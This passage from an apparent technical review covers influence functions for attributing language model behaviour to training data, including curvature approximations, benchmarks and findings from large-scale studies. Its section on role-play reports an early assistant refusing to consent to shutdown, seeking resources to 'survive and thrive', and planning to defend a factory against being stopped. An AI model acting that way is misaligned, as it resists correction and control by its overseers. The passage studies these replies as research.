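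A more basic difficulty is that the PBRF measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the model learned from it. Suppose a spam filter learned to recognise a certain fraud from a single email and now fits that email perfectly. The email's gradient is zero, so changing its weight leaves the PBRF at the trained parameters, and the email's influence score is zero. Yet a filter retrained without the email might let the fraud through. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* notes a related problem, that the influence formula contains no information about when an example was used during training.

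This matters less to an engineer examining one deployed filter than to someone who must remove a customer's data and needs to know how retraining would change the model. Bae and colleagues list data poisoning among the PBRF's possible uses, but a poisoner usually wants to affect a model that the victim hasn't trained yet.

They tested one of the original uses, finding mislabelled data. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a subset of MNIST, trained a multilayer perceptron on it, and ranked the examples by each one's PBRF influence on itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, whereas a random 20% of the examples would contain about 20% of them. Ranking by influence functions gave similar results.

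This shows that the ranking is useful, but random checking is a weak baseline. Mislabelled examples often have a high loss, and the experiment did not include a ranking by loss, which takes almost no computation. Koh and Liang's spam experiment included that comparison, and influence functions did better, but only for logistic regression. The test also doesn't show which target is right, since Wei and colleagues found that scores from ordinary further training detect mislabelled examples as well.

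*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the most prominent work to use the PBRF, checks its estimates against the PBRF but acknowledges leaving open how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training. It warns that the PBRF is so local that it probably misses changes like the formation of complex circuits inside a network. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026), a statistics paper, still finds no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

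### How long a prediction holds

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examined five of the method's assumptions to see which can be repaired, and found that four are less of a problem than they seem.

The influence formula can hold even when the loss isn't convex. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, a small change in an example's weight shifts that point slightly, at the rate the formula gives. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach the new point.

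They also criticise Bae and colleagues for still relying on convexity. This criticism has limited force because the curvature of the PBRF objective at θˢ is G + δI, which is positive in every direction even when the training loss is not convex.

The second assumption, an invertible Hessian, fails badly in practice. In their ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was only 0.0001. They propose holding the parameters fixed along directions without curvature and computing influence only along those with the largest absolute curvature. This makes the calculation stable but discards the nearly flat directions, which can contribute most of the score.

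The third and fourth assumptions concern the path of training. The Hessian formula leaves out the path, and an existing alternative adds up the effects of the training steps as if each were independent of the earlier ones. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term, which in principle makes it possible to account for the path correctly.

They found no repair for the fifth assumption, that the final parameters change in proportion to the weight of the example. Suppose two training runs start from the same parameters and process the data in the same order, but one gives an example slightly more weight. If s is the sum of the learning rates (the step sizes) so far, they proved that

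distance between the runs ≤ C ε s (1 + e²ᴬˢ)

Here C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradients, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The exponential dominates as training continues, so with A = 1, going from s = 1 to s = 5 multiplies the bound by about 13,000. Even a tiny difference in weight may then push the runs too far apart for a straight-line estimate to be accurate.

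They measured the distance between the runs, since an upper bound doesn't show that the runs separate. They took partly trained versions of BERT and a ResNet, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training. In both networks the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

To test how this affects the predictions, they then reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training and, after every step, correlated the influence scores with the changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it never rose much above 0.3 and faded more slowly. BERT's correlation faded more slowly with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser they had used to train it.

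When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradients, one of the two solvers that Koh and Liang had proposed, the correlation stayed around zero throughout. Conjugate gradients requires the curvature to be positive in every direction. Switching to conjugate residuals, a similar method without this requirement, restored the early correlation. Some earlier reports that influence functions fail may therefore be partly due to a poor choice of solver.

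Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of limited fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and they suggest using them for that purpose. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the one the model should have predicted, and trained for at most 50 steps. On film reviews with BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples from the same class. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

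Wei and colleagues also use further training as the standard, but for someone who has only a finished model, such as a public download, and so can't repeat its training. They measure the difference between continuing to train with an example and without it, averaged over 100 random data orders. On tabular data, products of gradients without any curvature matched this difference well at first, then less and less as training continued. Influence functions held up better, but never matched it as closely as the simple products had at their best. On CIFAR-10 and film reviews, every method matched it much less closely, and Wei and colleagues allow that the estimates there may not resemble further training at all.

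The lasting match on tabular data seems to conflict with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues saw. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since it cancels much of the random divergence between runs. Wei and colleagues found that more averaging brought the reference closer to the estimates in every case.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". In their account, the influence formula approximates how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. They traced the effect of changing an example's weight through every step of training. They proved that this effect approaches the influence formula, apart from a component along the flat directions, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles at a local minimum. The proof needs further conditions on the loss near its minima, but does not require convexity. If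 training ends instead at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction, they expect the effect to grow without limit. In a small regression network, the correlation between the traced effect and the formula rose to about 0.9 late in training. How long an influence estimate holds may therefore depend on whether training settles. Schioppa and colleagues had started from checkpoints of networks that were still changing.

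## How curvature approximations brought the method to large language models

The PBRF gave researchers a definite value to check an influence estimate against, but they still had no practical way to compute the estimate for a large language model. One obstacle was the inverse-Hessian-vector product, because LiSSA had to repeat its thousands of steps for every query. The other was that scoring a whole pretraining corpus, the text a language model first learns from, requires the gradient of every sequence in it. This takes about as much computation as training the model, and researchers usually repeated it for each query.

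Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image networks with 300 million parameters. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae, Cem Anil and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto then computed influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They replaced the iterative solver with an approximation of the curvature that is easy to invert, and they found two ways to reduce the computation needed for the gradients of training examples.

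### Two small matrices in place of a large one

The approximation builds on K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to train networks faster. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. For a language model with the usual loss, G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a token sampled from the model's own predictions. The matrix ggᵀ contains the product of every pair of entries in g.

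The label should be drawn at random from the model's own predictions, because using the true label can make the curvature estimate far too small. Suppose a model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.99. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output (the log-odds of "yes") is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The squared gradient is 0.01² if the answer is "yes" and 0.99² if it is "no", and the average of these, weighted by the model's probabilities, is also 0.0099. If the true label is "yes", using it alone gives a squared gradient of 0.0001, about a hundredth of the right value.

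K-FAC first treats the layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of G that pairs weights from different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

The next step uses the way a layer computes its gradient. Take a layer that turns M inputs into P outputs by multiplying them by a table of weights. Write aⱼ for input j and dᵢ for the derivative of the log-probability with respect to output i. The gradient for the weight that connects them is then

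dᵢ aⱼ

so M + P numbers determine all M × P entries of the gradient. The block's entry for two weights, one connecting input j to output i and the other connecting input l to output k, is the average of dᵢaⱼdₖaₗ over the training data. K-FAC replaces this average of a product by a product of averages:

average of (aⱼaₗ)(dᵢdₖ) ≈ (average of aⱼaₗ) × (average of dᵢdₖ)

This would be exact if a layer's inputs were independent of its output gradients. The averages of aⱼaₗ form an M-by-M matrix, A, and the averages of dᵢdₖ form a P-by-P matrix, S. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so nobody has to build the large matrix. If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same P-by-M shape as the weights, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is

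S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights.

| Matrix | Entries | Operations to invert |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| A or S | 1.68 × 10⁷ | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |

At four bytes per entry, the full block would fill more than a petabyte, while each factor takes 67 megabytes. The factors need to be inverted only once per model. After that, each query takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

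### The eigenvalue correction and damping

K-FAC's independence assumption can be badly wrong. In a layer with a single weight, the curvature is the average of a²d², where a is the input and d is the gradient. Suppose half the training data have a² = 9 and d² = 1, and the other half have a² = 1 and d² = 9. The true curvature is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages, 5 and 5, and gets 25. If large inputs coincide with large gradients instead, the true curvature is 41, and K-FAC still gives 25.

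In 2018 George and colleagues proposed a corrected version of K-FAC, called EK-FAC. K-FAC implies a set of perpendicular directions for each layer, one for every pairing of an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of S, and it takes the curvature in each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvatures again, by going through the data once more and averaging the squared component of each gradient along each direction. This produces one number per weight, which is few enough to store. In the single-weight example it gives exactly 9, or 41. With many weights the correction is only partial. As *Better Hessians Matter* points out, EK-FAC rescales K-FAC's directions without rotating them, so it can't fix directions that were wrong.

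The correction matters more in transformers, the networks behind large language models. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a layer's gradient is a sum of products like dᵢaⱼ, one for each token. The curvature for a sequence of T tokens would be T times that for a single token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and T² times if they were identical. For the 512-token sequences that Grosse and colleagues used, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. They expected the scaling to depend on the direction, because grammatical roles vary from token to token while topics persist through a passage. They therefore computed A and S as if tokens were independent, but used the full sums over tokens when they remeasured the curvatures.

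EK-FAC also makes damping easy. Adding a constant δ to K-FAC's block breaks its product form, so inverting A and S separately no longer gives the block's inverse. EK-FAC stores a curvature λ for every direction, so one can express the query's gradient in those directions, divide each component by λ + δ, and convert the result back.

Grosse and colleagues set δ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. This reduces the contribution of a direction with average curvature by 9%, and that of a direction with a hundredth of the average by 91%.

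The method needs a lot of memory. For a square layer, the eigenvectors of A and S and the corrected curvatures take three times as much space as the weights. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, which is common in transformers, they take 5.25 times as much. For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the correlations between the halves, which halved the memory for these matrices. Similar splits on a model with 810 million parameters changed the scores only slightly.

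### Searching a pretraining corpus

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query consisted of a prompt and a completion, and they looked for the training sequences that would most raise the completion's log-probability. They computed influence only through the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and held fixed the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier work had located factual knowledge in them. They acknowledged that leaving out the attention layers probably misses some patterns of influence.

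Once the inversion was solved, most of the computation went into the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues first tried to compute fewer of them. They filtered the training data with TF-IDF, an old document-search technique that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then computed gradients only for the 10,000 best matches for each query. But the filter discards any sequence that is related to the query in meaning but shares few words with it. It also makes comparisons between queries hard to interpret, since a difference in the top-ranked sequences may come from the filter.

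Their other technique, query batching, computes each training sequence's gradient once and reuses it for many queries. The gradient doesn't depend on the query, so it only has to be multiplied by each query's stored inverse-Hessian-vector product. Storing these products takes a lot of memory, because each is as large as the set of weights it covers. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's part to rank 32, which means writing the matrix as a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On the largest model, the scores were almost the same with and without compression, and hundreds of queries now fitted in memory.

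They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million unfiltered sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the TF-IDF filter had. They scanned at least 10 million, still only a fraction of the pretraining data. Computing gradients still took far more compute than any other step in most of their experiments. Timings in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) follow the same pattern. In one run, fitting EK-FAC took 45 minutes and scoring took 87.

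Treating layers as independent makes the influence score a sum with one term for each layer. Each term is itself a sum over the tokens of the training sequence, so researchers can see which layers and phrases a score came from. The breakdown by token is only a rough guide, because the gradient at one token also depends on the text before and after it.

### Accuracy and speed against LiSSA

To test EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared its scores with the PBRF. They used small networks trained on tables of data, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model with 810 million parameters. For each query, they took 500 training examples and measured the correlation between EK-FAC's estimates and the effects they obtained by optimising the PBRF objective. They ran the same test on LiSSA and on the plain product of the two gradients, which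 leaves out the curvature.

EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA on every task, and both were more accurate than the gradient product. For ten queries, EK-FAC was faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit it. Grosse and colleagues describe the speedup as orders of magnitude in one place and at least one order of magnitude in another.

The PBRF is a demanding test in one respect, since it lets all of a network's layers adjust together, while EK-FAC assumes they don't interact. But it doesn't involve retraining, so a high correlation means that EK-FAC computes the influence formula well, not that it predicts how a model would have turned out without a given document. Grosse and colleagues chose this standard because retraining would have taken too much computation and because they accepted that influence functions approximate something other than the effect of retraining.

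The evidence is also weaker for language models than for the small networks. It comes from five queries on the smallest of the four models, and the researchers had to approximate the PBRF by running many steps of an ordinary optimiser. Nobody checked the 52-billion-parameter model's scores against the PBRF.

### Other ways round the inversion

A year earlier, Schioppa and colleagues had reached the previous record of 300 million parameters with Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature, so the method can find those directions and their curvatures without building the full matrix. Inverting the Hessian within this small set of directions only requires dividing by their curvatures, but the method discards all other directions, including the flat ones.

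TRAK, which Park and colleagues developed in 2023, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, so the short vectors can replace the full ones. TRAK then corrects for curvature in the compressed space and averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data. The compression loses some detail in the gradients, and the averaging requires training extra models.

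For a large model, the random matrix is itself very large. Compressing the gradient of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra, from 2024, avoids this by compressing the layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them. One small matrix reduces the 4,096 inputs to 64 numbers, and another does the same for the output gradients. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other gives the 4,096 numbers. Each small matrix has 262,144 entries.

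Compressed gradients are small enough to store, so later queries don't require computing the training gradients again. But the survey of these methods in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the storage needed by TrackStar, a refinement of this approach, at up to 87 terabytes for one large web corpus. Grosse and colleagues doubted compression for a more basic reason. Multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions in parameter space about equally important, so no small set of them would be enough.

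Measurements in *dattri-LLM* (2026) support that doubt for larger models. The paper compares full EK-FAC with a version that compresses each side of a layer to 64 numbers, scoring both against a leave-one-out reference for a single training run. In the least demanding of three tests, compression raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.66 to 0.70. In the most demanding test, it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30, but it also cut the time for 64 queries from 57 minutes to two and the memory from 139 gigabytes to 40.

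Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, compared several of these methods on a tiny transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. They used scores from conjugate gradients as the reference, with 500 candidate training sequences for each query.

| Method | Rank correlation with reference | One-off preparation | Time per query |
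|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 75 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 68 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.071 | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

On these figures, EK-FAC overtakes conjugate gradients at the fifth query. The correlation of 0.612 is the highest in the table, but the rankings of the training sequences still differ considerably. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues did, lowered the correlation by about 15%.

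Park and colleagues designed TRAK to predict the outputs of retrained models, so it need not agree with an exact solution of the influence formula. But TRAK also did worse than EK-FAC on CIFAR-10, where Kreer and colleagues used retraining on random subsets as the standard.

### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues avoids the Hessian altogether. Starting from the trained parameters, they take ordinary training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. At many points along the way, they record the loss on every training example and every query. The influence of an example on a query is the covariance of their losses across these points. In the sign convention used here, the score is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together.

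The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why this works. Its parameter is 4, and the query is a new observation of 1. Let the parameter be 4 + u, where u is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The loss on the training example 10 is ½(u − 6)², and the loss on the query is ½(u + 3)². Their covariance is

−18σ² + ½σ⁴

For small σ, dividing by σ² gives −18, the influence score of the 10 in the earlier calculation. The random movement accounts for the inverse curvature automatically, because noisy parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. The pull towards the trained parameters acts as damping. The remaining term, ½σ⁴, comes from the curvature of the two individual losses, which the usual formula ignores.

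The sampling method works for any differentiable network, including its attention layers, and needs no preparation. But every sampled position requires evaluating the loss on all the training examples and queries. Kreer and colleagues timed the scoring of 400 training sequences against 18 queries on Pythia language models of different sizes, using 2,000 positions. For the largest models, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. The small number of scores gave sampling an advantage, because EK-FAC spent most of its time on fitting.

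When searching a corpus, the advantage shifts to EK-FAC with query batching. It needs one gradient per sequence, which takes about as much compute as three evaluations of the loss, so scanning 10 million sequences takes the equivalent of about 30 million evaluations. The other method needs 20 billion evaluations to scan the same sequences at 2,000 positions.

On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, sampling and EK-FAC were similarly accurate, as measured by the linear datamodeling score. Sampling scored slightly higher on small sets of training images and slightly lower on large ones, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, sampling did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well around a language model's parameters. They also acknowledge that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose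 the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, although the meaning of an influence score depends on both.

### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

All these methods sacrifice accuracy in the curvature for speed. More accurate curvature might not predict retraining any better, because the influence formula is itself only an approximation. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether it does, using networks small enough for the exact Hessian. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 1,617 images of digits, each eight by eight pixels. For every setting, they retrained about 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data, and computed linear datamodeling scores.

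Attribution was better throughout when the curvature was more accurate. The exact Hessian did best or about equal best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian with its layers treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table breaks the drop in attribution quality from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into steps, for a network with eight layers of 16 units. The researchers measured curvature error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checking how far the result was from the original gradient.

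| Step | Curvature error, 10 epochs | Attribution loss, 10 epochs | Curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Attribution loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Separating the layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Early in training, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian added little curvature error but accounted for most of the lost attribution accuracy. This fits poorly with the PBRF, under which the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the natural choice for a network that hasn't converged. But the 71.6% figure is rough, because the uncertainty is largest for short training and deep networks.

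In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes more than half of the curvature error in five of eight settings, but never more than 46% of the attribution loss. These results support only part of their conclusion that K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values cause most of the error and most of the attribution loss.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that the eigenvalue correction "does not clearly improve attribution" in small language models, and used plain K-FAC. They tested whether the scores pick out training sentences with a known property, which is different from testing whether they predict retrained outputs. Damping may also explain some of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues used none and discarded directions with almost no curvature, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues added damping, which reduces the effect of errors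 in small curvature values. In the language models, switching between K-FAC and EK-FAC left the rankings largely unchanged, while switching between query batching and random projection changed them noticeably, so the method of compressing gradients may matter more than the correction.

In 2025, Andrew Wang, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues introduced ASTRA, which refines the EK-FAC estimate with an iterative solver. It gave better attribution than EK-FAC alone on several kinds of network, which is further evidence that accuracy helps. Kreer and colleagues note that ASTRA needs hundreds of extra steps per query, which brings back some of the computation that EK-FAC avoided. EK-FAC is still regularly used without refinement. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), for example, applies it to the MLP layers of language models.

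### From a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretrained models, although many of their queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant. Bao and colleagues extended the formula to cover both stages. Write θ₁ for the parameters after pretraining and θ₂ for those after fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as if it minimised the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from θ₁:

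fine-tuning loss(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₁‖²

A change in the pretraining data shifts θ₁, and the penalty passes some of that shift on to θ₂. Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature λ, the fraction passed on is α/(λ + α). With α = 0.0001, about 1% of the shift is passed on where the curvature is 0.01, and all of it is passed on where the loss is flat, because the fine-tuning data don't constrain the parameters there.

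Apart from a constant factor, the score of a pretraining example z on a query q is

∇L(q, θ₂)ᵀ (G₂ + δ₂I)⁻¹ (G₁ + δ₁I)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁)

where G₁ and G₂ are the Gauss-Newton Hessians of the two stages, and δ₂ includes α. EK-FAC approximates both, so the second stage roughly doubles the preparation.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. To justify the assumption, Bao and colleagues measured two pairs of public models and found that fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their overall size. That makes the assumption more plausible, but the formula requires the stronger condition that fine-tuning would respond to a different starting point as if the penalty were there.

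They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned language model with 560 million parameters. The task was to find the sentences that state the answer to a question, such as where a certain person was born. In three trials of 200 questions, they measured how high the first correct sentence ranked and how many correct sentences reached the top ten. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage score beat the one-stage influence score, a keyword search and the gradient product on both measures. With damping of 10⁻⁴, its advantage over the one-stage score and the gradient product was small. Even the best results were far from perfect. The correlation of 0.612 in their comparison of solvers doesn't apply here, since that test involved a single stage of training and no facts to find.

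Bao and colleagues also asked dolly-v2-3b, a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters, where fortune cookies originated. Its answer was China. The Wikipedia article they found most influential for this answer says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. The article is clearly on topic, but they had restricted the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query before computing any scores, which may explain much of its relevance.

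## What influence functions showed about language models

A chatbot that asks a user not to shut it down might be copying a passage from its training data, blending many passages, or applying something more general it has learned. We can't tell which from its answer alone. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by looking at the training sequences with the highest influence scores. Other researchers have since used the same approach to study reasoning and grammar, and some retrained models to check the results.

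### Many small influences

For each query, Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million training sequences and examined the 500 highest scores. For most queries, they roughly followed a power law, so a few sequences scored far above the rest. In three cases the fitted curve had infinite variance, which implies that larger scans would keep finding much higher scores. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

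Even so, no single sequence dominated. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 (a rise of about 10% in probability) were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a score above 1. The completions were far too improbable for one such sequence to explain them, so they concluded that the model had learned them from many sequences together.

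Small scores don't rule out memorisation, however. For six test queries in which the model had to continue a famous passage, the top-ranked sequences always contained that passage. The top sequence for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* quotes it word for word but has a score of only 0.009, probably because the model already completes the sentence with near certainty and one more copy would add almost nothing.

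Grosse and colleagues found better evidence against copying by searching for it directly. They looked through training sequences that shared many words with the assistant's answers, where copied text should be easiest to find. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph with the same sequence of ideas. They acknowledge that the model may have memorised text in subtler ways.

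### From shared words to shared themes

The most consistent pattern was that the influential sequences changed with model size. In the shutdown query, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing".

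For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequence was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both texts share few words with the query but are about facing an end or a farewell.

The table gives examples that Grosse and colleagues chose for other queries, with their influence scores.

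| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Should an assistant trade harmlessness for helpfulness? | Comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing goals for AI agents (0.126) |
| Word problem about selling clips | Court document about clips on a lift (0.411) | Worked example about average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Search algorithm with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C (0.149) | The same algorithm in Java (0.015) |
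| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| How is inflation measured? | Economics notes that name the Consumer Price Index (0.122) | Economics notes that name the Consumer Price Index (0.055) |

The last row shows that the smaller model's lists could also be relevant for simple factual queries. In every row, the larger model's example scores lower, by a factor of 2 to 27. This may be because the larger model relies a little on each of many texts, but it could also be because the larger model already gives the completion a high probability, which any one text can raise only slightly.

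The way these examples were selected favours relevant ones. The Java program ranked third and the example about friends ranked second. Grosse and colleagues also left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. They applied the filter to both model sizes, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between the models. Crowdworkers who read the top sequences for seven queries, knowing nothing else about the experiment, judged most of the sequences relevant.

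Grosse and colleagues used translated queries for a test that didn't require anyone to judge relevance. They took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for a query about what water consists of, then measured how much those sequences influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size, which suggests that larger models store more of what they learn in a form shared across languages.

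Averaged over 50 queries, the influence of training examples was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model. Most of it came from the upper layers, nearest the output, for famous quotations and simple facts, and from the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

Ranking the sequences by one third of the layers at a time showed what each third contributed. One query was an answer in which the assistant said it wanted to gain resources to "survive and thrive". The top sequence for the upper layers was a management text that uses the same phrase about companies. For the middle layers, it was an article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, so the middle layers seem to carry the most abstract connections. Studies that compute influence only for the last layer, as Koh and Liang did with photographs of dogs and fish,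 would miss such connections in a language model.

### Role-play and planning

An early version of Anthropic's assistant sometimes answered as if it were a dangerous AI. Grosse and colleagues studied its replies about shutdown and gaining resources, as well as a plan for making paperclips that included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In the largest model, the most influential training sequences for the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines. Those for the other two replies were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and many discussed the paperclip scenario, a well-known thought experiment. None of the sequences contained sentences nearly identical to the replies.

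Grosse and colleagues concluded that the role-play came from imitation at a high level of abstraction. They treat their results as weak evidence against planning. If the model had reasoned that it should resist shutdown to reach a goal, they would expect texts about complex plans among the most influential sequences, and they found none. They concede that if the model learned to plan from a great many texts, perhaps no single text would rank near the top. They prefer imitation because it is the simpler explanation and accounts for what they saw.

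The lists are good evidence that the content of the replies came from fiction and articles about AI, but weak evidence of how the model produced those replies. A model that did plan would still need words and ideas to express its plan, and articles about paperclip-making machines would supply them, so the same texts could rank highly whether or not the model planned. Imitation and planning can also occur together, since a model may have to plan to imitate a character who plans.

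The limits that Grosse and colleagues list weaken the inference further. The scores describe pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. They can help explain why the model could produce such a reply before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave it. Searching only part of the pretraining data and analyzing only the MLP layers may also have hidden relevant texts, and a network might learn to plan by forming complex circuits that the method probably misses.

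### The order of words

Grosse and colleagues' finding about word order is a better test of the method, because it came from a controlled comparison and led to a prediction that others could check. They noticed that the top sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote artificial training sequences about invented facts and computed each one's influence. In one query, the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and only the name counted as the completion.

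Rewording a sequence hardly changed its influence if the name still came after the description. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost zero. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", reduced the influence sharply. Deleting the description from this reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its link to the office. A test with an invented chemical fact gave the same result.

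The effect also appeared in translation. Most of the top 100 sequences for an English-to-Mandarin query had the English text first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting 0.020 from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, a drop of about a factor of ten.

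"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests that reversing a training sentence weakens its influence because the network handles the two halves differently. It represents words it has already read in its lower layers and forms detailed predictions in its upper ones. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" changes how the model reads the name and predicts the office, but predicting the name from the office uses different weights.

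If this is right, a model trained on a fact in one order should fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Reversal Curse* without using influence functions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first, another 30 always had the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on new wordings.

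| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on facts with the name before the description had not learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. When given the description, the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. This held for four model sizes with three training runs each. Larger datasets didn't help, nor did adding other facts in both orders. But the models could reverse a fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so they had no general difficulty with the logic.

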